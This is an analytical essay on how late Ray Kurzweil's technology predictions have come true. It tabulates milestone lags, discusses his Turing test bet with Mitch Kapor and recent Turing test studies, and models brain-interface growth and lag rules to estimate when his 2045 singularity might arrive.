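Rennie found this pattern throughout the book, where Kurzweil joins correct statements to nearly correct ones. His best example concerns cancer. In the main text, Kurzweil says only that a new class of drugs will help to reduce the disease. But in an imagined conversation in the same book, a woman from the future tells him that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and he answers that he had not been willing to predict that. The book therefore contains a passage that would be right whether the drugs only helped to reduce cancer or did much more.

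Kurzweil's main defence is that he predicted by decades, not by single years. The book gives predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029, so he counts a 2009 prediction that comes true in 2011 or 2012 as essentially correct. He adds that his critics said these things would take many decades or never happen, not that he would be a few years out. If a computer passes the Turing test in 2033, he will lose his 2029 bet, but he thinks people should still say his vision was right.

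This is a reasonable defence of his general outlook. Someone who foresaw in 1999 that people would carry networked computers in their pockets understood the next decade better than someone who denied it. It is a much weaker defence of his dates. The chapter on 2009 opens with "It is now 2009", and being three years late on a prediction made ten years ahead is an error of 30%. The defence also does not cover the predictions that were still false in 2019.

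A correct prediction also doesn't prove much if the thing was already happening. Kurzweil's admirers often cite his 1990 forecast of portable computers connected to worldwide libraries and databases. Rennie points out that the French were already using millions of Minitel terminals, which the state had been giving to telephone subscribers since 1981, to look up numbers, buy train tickets and chat with strangers. No one has worked out what share of these predictions a well-informed person in 1999 would have got right, so the percentages have no baseline. Armstrong judged that even 30% was much better than chance for claims this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

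The volunteers' scores are the most useful, but many of the volunteers came from LessWrong, and some may not have known of obscure products that would have changed their grades. Nobody showed them Kurzweil's case for each prediction and asked them to grade it again. Still, their errors would have to be enormous to turn 42% into 86%. The drop from 30–42% at ten years to 24% at twenty is what we would expect if his predictions run later the further ahead he looks, but it doesn't prove this, because his predictions for 2019 were also bolder.

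### Measuring the lag

A prediction that misses its date can still come true later, and many of Kurzweil's would stay true once they did. Armstrong's readers therefore suggested grading the 2019 list again in 2029 and 2039. Another method, which doesn't require waiting, is to record when individual milestones arrived. The table below does this for ten of them. For milestones that have not arrived, the lag is counted to 2026, so it is a minimum.

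| Milestone | Year of prediction | Predicted for | Realised | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer beats the world chess champion | 1990 | 1998 | 1997 | −1 |
| 1,000 dollars buys a trillion calculations per second | 1999 | 2009 | 2009 | 0 |
| Neural networks in wide use | 1999 | 2019 | by 2019 | 0 or less |
| Supercomputer reaches 20 petaflops | 1999 | 2009 | 2012 | 3 |
| Speech translation by phone in common use | 1999 | 2009 | about 2018 | about 9 |
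| Driverless cars in use | 1999 | 2009 | 2020 | 11 |
| Most text produced by dictation | 1999 | 2009 | not yet | at least 17 |
| Convincing virtual touch widely available | 1999 | 2019 | not yet | at least 7 |
| Circuits of carbon nanotubes prevalent | 1999 | 2019 | not yet | at least 7 |
| Life expectancy above 100 | 1999 | 2019 | not yet | at least 7 |

Kurzweil says he predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the world chess champion "by 1998". Deep Blue did so in 1997, a year before that deadline, but other accounts give the deadline as 2000, which would make the win three years early.

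The figure of a trillion calculations per second comes from Kurzweil's own list of parts for a 2009 computer. The list includes a graphics card with a peak speed of one to two trillion operations per second for about 500 dollars, and the rest of the computer for another 500. Peak speed overstates performance, since real programs rarely reach it. But the hardware was available on time, so the shortfall in price-performance in the 2020s began later.

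Kurzweil's supercomputer prediction shows that a large error in quantity can be a small error in time. He had said that the best machine of 2009 would run at 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion operations per second, his estimate for a human brain. In 2009 IBM's Roadrunner ran at just over one. A critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", and Kurzweil replied that it was off by a few years. The prediction was too high by a factor of nearly twenty, but supercomputers were improving so fast that IBM had scheduled a 20-petaflop machine, Sequoia, for 2012.

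Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would commonly use speech translation for many pairs of languages, so the lag depends on what counts as common use. He reports that the first translation apps for mobile phones appeared during 2009 and were among the most popular applications by December, which would make the lag zero. A reader who returned to Armstrong's post in 2020 judged that machine translation in ordinary conversation had come true only "within the last few years". A rough midpoint for that period is 2018, which gives a lag of nine years. The 2022 reviewer still found the translations comically bad, so the lag may be longer.

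Driverless cars have a similar history. Google's test cars had already driven thousands of miles by early 2011, but Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, did not open a taxi service without human drivers in the Phoenix area until 2020. Kurzweil had expected driverless cars to appear first on motorways, guided by sensors in the road, but Waymo's cars carry their own sensors and started on suburban streets. The eleven-year lag therefore applies to the general idea of driverless cars, not to the system he described.

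Dictation is the most telling failure, because speech recognition was Kurzweil's own field. According to Wikipedia's list, he expected a voice-activated typewriter by 1985, three years after he founded a company to build one. In 1999 he predicted that people would dictate most text by 2009. A good dictation app for the iPhone arrived in December 2009, and he graded the prediction partly correct. The technology was about on time, but people have still not switched from typing to dictation as he assumed they would.

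### Why the missing milestones matter

The six milestones that have arrived were late by 3.7 years on average, counting neural networks as exactly on time. This average makes Kurzweil look more accurate than he has been, because it leaves out the four predictions that have gone worst. A milestone enters the average only when it happens, so at any moment the slow ones are missing. Statisticians call such data censored, meaning that the observer knows the true value is above a certain number, but not how far above.

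Including the four missing milestones at their minimum lags raises the average to at least 6 years. Each of those lags grows by a year for every year the milestone remains missing. If all four are still missing in 2036, the average for the same ten predictions will be at least 10 years. If any of them never happens, the average is undefined.

These figures describe ten well-known predictions, not a random sample of the hundreds he has made, and a different ten would give a different average. Whichever predictions were chosen, leaving out unrealised milestones would make him look more punctual than he is.

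Kurzweil has kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, but his date for a milestone in life expectancy has moved later. In his 2001 essay he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Anyone who lived until then could expect to live indefinitely. The actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 in the world as a whole, and much of the world's gain came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 he was giving 2029 as the date, which was eighteen years later than his original prediction and thirteen years away instead of ten.

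Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would take place remotely. Both predictions were false in 2019 but looked true for a while in 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and schools. The technology had been good enough for some time, but most people preferred to meet in person. Recording the predictions as one year late would therefore wrongly attribute the change to the law of accelerating returns instead of the pandemic.

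### The missing robot bee

A much larger lag, of 23 years or more, comes from the labels on Kurzweil's price-performance chart, which mark when 1,000 dollars buys the computing power of an insect's, a mouse's and a human's brain. In *Singularity missed* (2024), Filip Piekniewski, who writes a sceptical blog on AI, accepts the curve but disputes the labels. He notes that the chart puts insect-level computing in 2001 and asks what an insect can do.

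A bee can fly for miles through unfamiliar country, recognise a particular kind of flower, collect nectar and return to the hive without satellite navigation, many times a day. Piekniewski suggests that the military equivalent would be a drone that carries a grenade for miles into enemy territory, picks a target, drops the grenade and flies home. Armies have good reason to want such a drone, yet in 2024 the drones over Ukraine were still under remote control. If insect-level ability was due in 2001 and had not arrived in 2024, the chart was at least 23 years behind, and Piekniewski concludes that nobody should expect human-like intelligence before the late 2040s.

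His example also casts doubt on a prediction that Kurzweil claimed as a success, that "unmanned intelligent airborne devices" would dominate warfare by 2009. Kurzweil defended it in 2010 by pointing to American drones in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which were unmanned but flown by people on the ground. "Intelligent" presumably refers to the ability that Piekniewski found missing fourteen years later.

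The 23 years overstate how late Kurzweil is, however, because the chart plots only hardware and he expects the software to follow later. For human intelligence, he allows about six years between the two, from 2023 to 2029. If the same gap applies to insects, the robot bee was due in 2007 and was 17 years late in 2024. That is still a long delay, and it is in software and robotics rather than in the price of computing.

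Battlefield evidence is also indirect. An army may keep a pilot in control because it wants a person to choose the target, or because it trusts a cheap and familiar system, even when engineers could build something more autonomous. The absence of such a weapon from the battlefield is therefore weaker evidence that it can't be built than its absence from laboratories would be.

No autonomous drone from 2025 or 2026, however good, can make the 2001 date correct. If a drone did the bee's whole job for the first time in 2025, the prediction was 24 years late, or 25 if it happened in 2026. That would give an exact lag in place of Piekniewski's minimum. To do the whole job, the drone would have to find its way over unfamiliar ground, choose its own target and return. A drone that flies only the final stretch by itself, after a pilot has picked the target, does one part of the job.

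Piekniewski's argument fails in the step from bees to people because machines have not acquired the abilities of animals in the order of the labels on the chart. He assumes that they will roughly follow that order, so that a delay at the insect stage delays every later stage by as much. But Deep Blue beat the best human chess player in 1997, four years before the chart shows 1,000 dollars buying the computing power of an insect, and neural networks were translating conversations while drones still needed pilots. The lack of a machine with a bee's abilities is good evidence that the labels are a poor guide to what computers can do, so it is also a poor guide to when they will match people.

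### What tends to come early and what comes late

Kurzweil's timing has been best for things that depend almost entirely on computing power. Chess is the clearest case, since its rules are fixed and Deep Blue won largely by searching more positions than any person could. Cheap computers reached the speed he predicted for 2009 on time, while supercomputers reached their predicted speed three years late.

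Software that has to cope with the ordinary world takes longer. The first versions of speech translation and phone dictation arrived close to the date Kurzweil gave, and working prototypes of driverless cars came only a little later. Translation and driverless cars then took about another decade to become reliable enough for everyday use. Kurzweil and his critics can disagree about whether he was right about the same product because he counts a prediction as fulfilled when the first version appears, while they wait until people rely on it.

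Kurzweil's predictions about bodies, materials and habits have the worst record. Those on life expectancy, virtual touch, nanotube circuits and the switch from typing to speaking are all overdue. The reader who went back to Armstrong's results in 2020 had also noticed, ten years earlier, that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change and did much better on software.

That difference matters for the 2045 date. The singularity as Kurzweil defined it in 2005 belongs with the software predictions, which have tended to come true within about a decade of their dates. The merger he describes in his 2024 book depends on medicine, new materials and people's willingness to have the procedure, and none of the table's predictions in those fields has come true yet.

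## Is the 2029 milestone on time, and what does it say about 2045?

Kurzweil predicts that machines will reach human level by 2029 and that people will merge with them by 2045. These predictions can come true separately. At the end of 2026, the first looks on time. AI can pass for a person in a short conversation and has solved problems that the best mathematicians could not, although it has yet to pass the much longer test Kurzweil tied to his date. The second prediction depends on connecting computers to brains. At the historical pace of progress, an interface of the size it requires would arrive around 2120.

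### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil and Kapor made their bet in 2002. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, *Bet 1*, 2002). The full rules appear in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002). A committee of three, with one member from each side and one from the middle ground, selects three judges and three people to compete with the computer. Each judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours, for a total of 24 hours per trial, and a session has at least three trials. All the candidates may invent their life stories, and the judges may not use machine intelligence.

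To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three human candidates. The ranking makes the test harder because even a judge who thinks all four candidates are human must put one of them last.

Luck also plays a part with so few judges. If a computer were so convincing that each judge could only guess at random which of the four was the machine, it would fool at least two judges in 84% of trials. It would still need a good enough ranking.

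Kurzweil wins his bet if a computer passes the Turing test before the end of 2029. The bet was still open in October 2025. By then, 525 people had answered Barnett's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), and together they gave AI an 85% chance of passing in time.

### Passing a shorter test

AI has already passed an easier version of the Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) describe experiments they began in 2025. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. The 284 participants were undergraduates and paid online workers, who took turns as judges and as the people being judged over 1,023 games.

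Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73% of its games. They picked Meta's LLaMa 3.1 in 56%, which is close to chance, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges could recognise a weak machine. The researchers told both modern models to play an introverted young person who uses slang. When they told GPT-4.5 to convince the judge but gave it no character to play, its share fell to 36%.

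| | The Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Length | two hours with each candidate | five minutes for both candidates together; fifteen in a later study |
| Candidates | one computer and three people | one computer and one person |
| Judges | three people whom a committee selects | students and paid online workers |
| To pass | fool two of three judges, and rank level with or above two of three people | judges do no better than chance |

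The most important difference is length. In the fifteen-minute study, judges took the newer GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games and LLaMa 3.1 in 56%, so both models passed again. But all the judges in that study were online workers, and in the five-minute games online workers had picked LLaMa 3.1 65% of the time. Tripling the time may have lowered the model's score by nine percentage points, although a difference of that size could be chance. If each further tripling lowered it by the same amount, judges would pick LLaMa 3.1 about 38% of the time after two hours. Two measurements of a model from 2024 are a poor basis for predicting how the best models of 2029 will do, but they suggest that a pass at fifteen minutes doesn't settle the bet. Jones and Bergen also list tests of an hour or more as future work.

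Kurzweil expected such disputes. When the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old had passed the Turing test, he disagreed. The Verge Today's *Ray kurzweil and others say turing test not passed* quotes his earlier prediction that the first claims "will be debunked by knowledgeable observers, probably including myself". The chatbot also claimed to be writing in a second language, which gave it an excuse for its mistakes. GPT-4.5 used a milder version of the same trick with its slang-using character, but it had to beat a real person in a direct comparison.

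The experiments also raise doubts about what the test measures. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". This fits Kurzweil's remark that a machine would have to hide its abilities to pass, but it weakens the test as a sign of human-level intelligence.

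The milestone could also be late, and Kurzweil could lose the bet, because nobody prepares a model for the test, even if one could pass. Researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) from CHIA, a University of Cambridge centre for AI research. A model that admits to being an AI fails at once, so someone would have to prepare one specially to deceive people for two hours.

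### What AI can do in late 2026

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence of AI's ability. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, as *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's users certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026).

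AI has also caught up with experts at predicting events, a task where no computer can check the answer in advance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasters on questions from May to August and found a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points per question.

AI models are still weak at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI-safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, newer models scored near or below chance. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm"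 between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

An AI with that weakness can't yet do nearly every intellectual task a person can, so AI has not reached the human-level milestone. But Kurzweil's deadline is still three years away, and machines are already doing in mathematics what he expected of them in 2029.

### What the merger requires

Kurzweil connects 2029 to 2045 through a history of the universe in six "epochs". Humanity is in the fourth, in which people build tools that store and process information outside their heads. Passing the Turing test will bring us to the fifth, in which human thought merges with digital technology. He expects people in the 2030s to link the upper ranges of the neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. He writes that the artificial part of the mind will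 by then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and many millions of times by 2045.

By those numbers, people would need working connections earlier, by about 2032. Going from thousands to millions takes ten doublings, or just over thirteen years at the sixteen months Kurzweil gives for each doubling of computing price-performance.

Kurzweil expects nanorobots to do most of the work of connecting minds to the cloud. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, an article from a Romanian news agency, describes his plan for tiny devices that enter the brain through capillaries, the narrowest blood vessels. Researchers already study small devices that could carry drugs to chosen parts of the body. Connecting a mind to the cloud is much harder. A robot narrower than a capillary would have to stop near the right neuron, detect its signals, send signals back, and get power and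 instructions from outside the skull. Kurzweil can't use his usual method to date this, because he would need a starting value for his exponential curve, and there is no series of working brain nanorobots to measure.

Electrodes do have such a series. Letters from Prometheus gives a target of a few million to a few tens of millions of channels, each a separate line of communication with the brain. Ten million channels would be one for every 10,000 neurons, so Kurzweil's prediction does not require a connection to every cell.

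Today's implants have far fewer electrodes. The Utah array, a small square of stiff needles that surgeons first implanted in a paralysed man in 2004, has about 100. Neuralink's implant, which people have had since 2024, has 1,024 on flexible threads. Precision Neuroscience placed 4,096 on the surface of a patient's brain in 2024, but only during an operation. About 1,000 electrodes is therefore a fair starting point for a device that stays in the body. The tenfold rise from the Utah array to Neuralink took twenty years, or about six years per doubling.

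### Thirteen doublings

Laboratory research gives a longer record. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording examined 56 studies from five decades and found that the largest number of neurons recorded at once had grown roughly exponentially, doubling every 7.4 ± 0.4 years. They calculated that researchers would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within roughly 15 years. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) reports that this forecast has largely held, since recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine. So this trend, unlike many of Kurzweil's predictions, has matched later results so far.

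Going from 1,000 channels to ten million means multiplying by 10,000:

10,000 ≈ 2¹³·³, so it takes about 13.3 doublings.

At seven years each, that is 93 years. At 7.4 years each, it is 98.

The calculation assumes that the number of channels in human implants will grow as fast as the number of neurons in laboratory recordings. These counts differ because one electrode picks up several nearby neurons and one neuron can show up on several electrodes. Most laboratory recordings also come from animals, in which researchers can try devices long before the devices are safe enough for people. Even so, channel counts in human implants have grown at close to the laboratory rate since 2004.

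Later estimates of the doubling time vary. Stevenson Lab's page *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* gives about seven years. xcorr's 2021 neuroscience blog post, *accelerating progress in brain recording tech*, reports that Stevenson had also published a figure of six years, and argues that the actual doubling time is even shorter. The table applies each estimate to the same task, starting from 1,000 channels in 2026.

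| Doubling time | Basis | Ten million channels in about |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 2124 |
| 7 years | Stevenson Lab | 2119 |
| 6 years | Stevenson's update, as xcorr reports it | 2106 |
| 4.5 to 5.6 years | Stevenson's later reanalysis, as xcorr reports it | 2086 to 2100 |
| 3.6 years | xcorr, accelerating curve | 2074 |
| 2 years | xcorr, optical imaging | 2053 |

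Much of the disagreement comes from statistics. A straight-line fit to the logarithms gives every study equal weight. xcorr found a shorter doubling time with a method that gives more weight to the largest recordings. These are mostly recent, so the method shortens the estimate if progress has sped up. A curve with built-in acceleration fitted better still and put the current doubling time at 3.6 years. Kurzweil likewise argues that exponential growth in computing is itself accelerating. However, the more recent physics review *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* finds that progress over the last decade kept essentially the same pace as in the previous five decades. The case for acceleration is therefore doubtful, and even the accelerating curve reaches only about a million neurons by 2045.

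Even a lower target of three million channels, near the bottom of the range, would take 85 years at the original pace, too long to meet the 2045 date. To reach ten million by 2045, the number of channels would have to double every seventeen months, almost as fast as computing is improving by Kurzweil's current figures.

### What could break the trend

Recording neurons with light is the most promising way to speed up progress. Microscopes can watch many neurons at once if researchers make the active cells glow, and xcorr found that the number recorded this way doubles in a little under two years. Phone cameras and fibre-optic networks have created a huge market for cheap light sensors, which brain researchers can also use. But brain tissue scatters light, which makes it hard to see far below the surface. The method also needs cells that glow, which are easier to produce in a laboratory mouse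 than in a person.

Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, suggested that molecular biology might advance even faster than computer speeds and provide new ways to get data out of the brain. The "ticker tapes" are molecules that would record a cell's activity for scientists to read afterwards. These records could greatly increase what researchers know about the brain, but they couldn't support a live connection to the cloud, which needs data in real time.

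Electrodes should keep improving. In IEEE Spectrum's *Eavesdropping on the Brain With 10,000 Electrodes*, a developer of Neuropixels, the leading silicon probes for animal research, expects a long period of growth like Moore's law. But exponential growth with a seven-year doubling time is too slow for 2045. The number of electrodes can also overstate how much a device records at once. Two Neuropixels probes in one mouse covered more than 6,000 recording sites, but each probe reads only hundreds at a time and switches between them.

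Other obstacles could slow or stop the trend. Musacchio lists the limits that Stevenson and Kording saw in 2011: probes push tissue aside, some methods are toxic, glowing markers fade, and the signals of neighbouring neurons are hard to separate with software. The doubling times above also all describe reading from the brain, and a device could have ten million recording channels without making its owner any cleverer. Kurzweil's cloud neurons would have to send their results back, which means stimulating millions of places precisely without damage.

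### Does success with AI support 2045?

If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil's supporters will treat it as evidence for 2045. AI Impacts notes that both dates appear to rest on the same justification, his projection of computing growth and the study of the brain. If computing growth and brain research had produced human-level AI by 2029, that would be a good reason to trust them until 2045.

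But computing has fallen behind that curve, and language models were developed with little use of brain scans, so the first date can be right even though the reasoning behind both is wrong. If the 2029 milestone arrives on time, it will show that Kurzweil judged AI better than most of his critics did, which deserves some weight, but it will be weak evidence about how soon surgeons will be able to install ten million channels.

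How much the 2029 milestone matters for 2045 also depends on which of Kurzweil's definitions of the singularity applies. In 2005 he defined it by machines that redesign themselves. Human-level AI in 2029 would be direct progress towards those machines, and might bring them well before 2045. His 2024 definition is a merger of humans with AI, which also requires brain interfaces, and these are decades behind schedule even though AI is on time or early.

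Kurzweil replies that the two halves will converge, because he expects self-improving AI and maturing nanotechnology to arrive together in the 2030s. He points out that neural networks already help medical research by simulating biology. A trend that human researchers produced over seventy years may be a poor guide to what millions of tireless AI researchers could do.

If interfaces keep doubling their channels every 7.4 years until 2029, he needs them to double every fifteen months after that to reach ten million by 2045, which is six times as fast. If the speed-up begins only in 2035, it must be ninefold. Neither speed-up is absurd for design work, where AI could lay out chips, test them in simulation and sort the signals. Testing implants in people is harder to speed up, because doctors can find out directly whether an implant still works safely after five years only by leaving it in someone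 for five years. They could avoid that wait only if simulations became so reliable that regulators and patients accepted them instead.

Four tenfold jumps would be enough, so engineers would not need thirteen separate generations of implant. If the jumps were spread evenly from 2029 to 2045, each would have four years, while the last one took twenty. The first would put a lasting implant with about 10,000 channels into people by 2033, rather than around 2050 as on the old trend.

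## What date follows if the lag is constant, proportional or growing?

Many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 came true about ten years late. That lag is compatible with a singularity in 2055, 2091 or 2257, depending on how lateness changes as a forecaster looks further ahead. Any estimate has to assume a rule for this change, because 2045 was 40 years away when Kurzweil set the date, and none of his predictions that far ahead has come due. The singularity dates below are original calculations from simple formulas, not published forecasts.

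### Three rules that agree at ten years

Under a constant lag, every milestone is late by the same number of years, c, however far ahead the forecaster was looking. The singularity then arrives in

2045 + c.

A constant lag of ten years moves the singularity from 2045 to 2055. Piekniewski's *Singularity missed* found insect-level machines to be 23 years overdue, and a lag of that length gives 2068. Human-level AI moves from 2029 to 2039 or 2052, so it still comes sixteen years before the singularity.

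Under a proportional lag, everything takes k times as long as predicted, counting from the base year b:

b + k(2045 − b).

A ten-year lag on a ten-year prediction means k = 2. In 1999, when Kurzweil made the predictions for 2009, the year 2045 was 46 years away, and doubling that wait gives 2091. Counting from 2005, when he set the date, gives 2085. This rule also doubles the gaps between milestones. Human-level AI, which he predicted in 1999 for 2029, would arrive in 2059, 32 years before a singularity in 2091.

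A growing lag rises faster than the horizon. A simple version makes it proportional to the square of the horizon, h:

lag = a × h².

If the lag grows with the square of the horizon, a ten-year delay at a ten-year horizon gives a coefficient, a, of 0.1. For the 46 years from 1999 to 2045, the lag is 0.1 × 46², or about 212 years, which puts the singularity in 2257. Counting from 2005 gives a 40-year horizon, a lag of 160 years and a date of 2205.

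There is nothing special about the square. All three rules are cases of one formula,

lag = 10 × (h/10)^p,

where p is 0 for a constant lag, 1 for a proportional lag and 2 for the square. Values in between are just as possible: from 1999, p = 0.5 gives 2066 and p = 1.5 gives 2144. Every version gives exactly ten years at a ten-year horizon. Even a perfect record of ten-year predictions therefore couldn't show which one is right.

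| Model | Assumption | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant lag | 10 years | 2055 |
| Constant lag | 23 years | 2068 |
| Proportional lag | k = 2, from 2005 | 2085 |
| Proportional lag | k = 2, from 1999 | 2091 |
| Lag grows with the square of the horizon | 10 years at a 10-year horizon, from 2005 | 2205 |
| Lag grows with the square of the horizon | 10 years at a 10-year horizon, from 1999 | 2257 |
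| Receding date | slips half a year per year from 2026 | 2064 |
| Receding date | slips a year or more per year | never |
| Growth levels off | ceiling below the threshold | never |

### Wrong levels and wrong speeds

The rules correspond to different mistakes about an exponential curve. Suppose a forecaster expects some quantity to double every D years from a starting level P, and expects a milestone when it reaches a threshold T. Getting there takes log₂(T/P) doublings, so the predicted wait is

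h = D × log₂(T/P).

If the true starting level is lower than the forecaster thought by a factor of m, the curve needs log₂ m extra doublings, which take D × log₂ m years. This delay doesn't depend on the threshold, so the lag is constant: near and distant milestones are late by the same amount. Setting the threshold too low by a factor of m would make the forecast early by the same number of years. On such a curve, revising the estimate of the brain's computing capacity by a given factor therefore shifts the date by a fixed number of years, and so does revising Kurzweil's billionfold threshold, which AI Impacts considers arbitrary.

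If the starting level is right but each doubling takes k times as long as expected, the whole wait is k × h instead of h, so the lag is proportional to h.

Overestimating the starting level of computing power and overestimating its growth rate can produce the same delay at first. By a rule of thumb that Kurzweil gave in 2005, doubling every year multiplies computing power by a thousand in ten years and by a billion in thirty. If computing had really started from a level 1,000 times lower, it would reach the thousandfold mark after twenty years and the billionfold mark after forty. If the starting level were right but computing power doubled only every two years, it would reach those marks after twenty and sixty years. Either mistake would make the thousandfold mark ten years late, so a check at that point could not tell them apart.

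Kurzweil is confident in his dates because he thinks about errors of level, such as being off by a factor of 100. He noted in his 2001 essay that such an error then amounted to about six years and would amount to less later in the century. That is correct on his accelerating curve, where a hundredfold error delays a date by nearly six years in the early 2020s and by four and a half in 2045, so the lag shrinks for later dates.

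The argument depends on Kurzweil having the speed right, and a modest error in speed has a larger effect on the date. If each doubling takes 16 months instead of 12, a 40-year wait becomes 53 years, and the date moves from 2045 to 2058.

His price-performance curve combines the two kinds of error. The curve passed 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for 1,000 dollars in 2017, but real chips reached that level in 2023, six years late. If computing now keeps to the 16-month doubling time that Kurzweil reports, 10¹⁶ arrives in 2031 instead of 2023, 10²⁰ in 2049 instead of 2034, and 10²⁶ in 2076 instead of 2049. The lag rises from 6 years to 8, 15 and 27. As a share of the time from 1999 to the predicted date, it rises from a third to more than half, whereas a proportional lag would stay at a third. The lag grows this fast because the doubling time on his curve keeps getting shorter.

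The square rule describes a technology whose progress keeps slowing down. If the forecaster expected one doubling a year, the first would take 1.1 years, the tenth 2.9 years and the forty-sixth just over ten years.

Growth can also level off. On an S-curve that starts far below a ceiling C, a milestone at level T comes later than it would on a pure exponential by about

D × log₂(1/(1 − T/C)).

At half the ceiling, the lag is one doubling time. It grows to 3.3 doubling times at 90% of the ceiling and 6.6 at 99%, and a milestone above the ceiling never arrives. With yearly doublings, the halfway milestone would arrive only one year late, which gives little warning that a target slightly more than twice as high will never be reached.

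Kurzweil expects each technology to level off and a new one to take over. But the successor may not be ready. If growth pauses for eight years between two technologies, everything above the old ceiling arrives a constant eight years late. This lag would not have been visible in any of the earlier milestones.

### When the date keeps moving

Forecasters often revise a date as it approaches. Suppose that the predicted date of the singularity is 2045 in 2026 and slips by s years in every calendar year after that. After x years the prediction is 2045 + sx, and the calendar has reached 2026 + x. The event happens when the two are equal:

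2026 + x = 2045 + sx, so x = 19/(1 − s).

If the predicted date slips by s years every year, the arrival date is 2026 + 19/(1 − s). That gives 2064 for a slip of half a year per year, and 2216 for a slip of nine-tenths of a year. At s = 1 the date always stays 19 years away, and above that the wait grows.

If the predicted date slips by s years each year, the lag is proportional, with a base year of 2026. The 19 years remaining until 2045 stretch by a factor of k = 1/(1 − s), which moves the date to 2026 + 19k. A slip of half a year per year gives k = 2.

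The equivalence also explains why forecast dates keep moving later. If a forecaster checks the true state of the technology every year but always believes it is advancing twice as fast as it is, the forecast date will slip by half a year every year. A forecaster who had only misjudged the starting level would move the date just once, on finding the mistake.

Both 2064 and 2091 follow from progress at half the expected speed, but with different starting years. If 19 years of progress remain in 2026, they would take 38 years at half speed, which gives 2064. If everything has run at half speed since 1999, only 13½ years of the expected progress had happened by 2026, and the other 32½ would take 65 years, which gives 2091.

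Kurzweil kept his 2045 date in his 2024 book, even though computing had fallen behind his curve. Fusion power and space telescopes are better cases for studying how predicted dates slip, because their experts and managers keep publishing new ones.

The old joke that fusion is 30 years away and always will be describes a promised date that slips by one year per year. Turchi (2022) suggests in *Fusion power's future*, a letter drawing on 60 years in plasma physics, that the date slipped faster. The promised wait for a reactor matched the age of the research, at 10 years in the tenth year, 20 in the twentieth and 30 in the thirtieth. The promised date therefore moved from the 20th year of research to the 40th and then the 60th, a slip of two years per year.

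More recent expectations for fusion are better. Shutaro Takeda, who studies the prospects for fusion, reviewed 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that predicted when it would arrive. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away*, Takeda reports that scientists put fusion 28.3 years away two decades ago and 17.8 years away now. The expected wait fell by 10.5 years in 20 years, so the date slipped by 0.475 years per year. If that continued, fusion would take 34 years instead of 17.8. Applying the same slip to 2045 gives 2062.

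But the rate of slippage has varied. Takeda's (2023) review found that expectations worsened from 1985 until the 2000s and then improved. Pessimism about a demonstration plant peaked in 2006, when the plant was expected to be 29.2 years away. While the expected wait was growing, the expected date slipped by more than one year per year, so the formula would have implied that fusion would never arrive.

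Extrapolating from past delays gave too late a launch date for the James Webb Space Telescope. The 2018 xkcd comic *JWST Delays* plotted the telescope's planned launch dates against the years in which NASA had announced them. The planned date had slipped by about eight months per year, and extending that trend gave a launch in late 2026, but the telescope launched in 2021.

The slippage formula would have done better a decade earlier. According to the dates in explain xkcd's *JWST Delays*, planners in 1997 expected to launch in 10 years and took 24, in 2003 expected 8 and took 18, and in 2008 expected 6 and took 13. Each time, the launch took a little more than twice as long as planned, which fits a proportional lag with k just above 2. Extending the slip between 1997 and 2008 would have given a launch in 2024, three years too late, while the official date of 2014 was seven years too early.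 By 2018 the official date was right and the extrapolation was off by five years, because the slippage had almost stopped.

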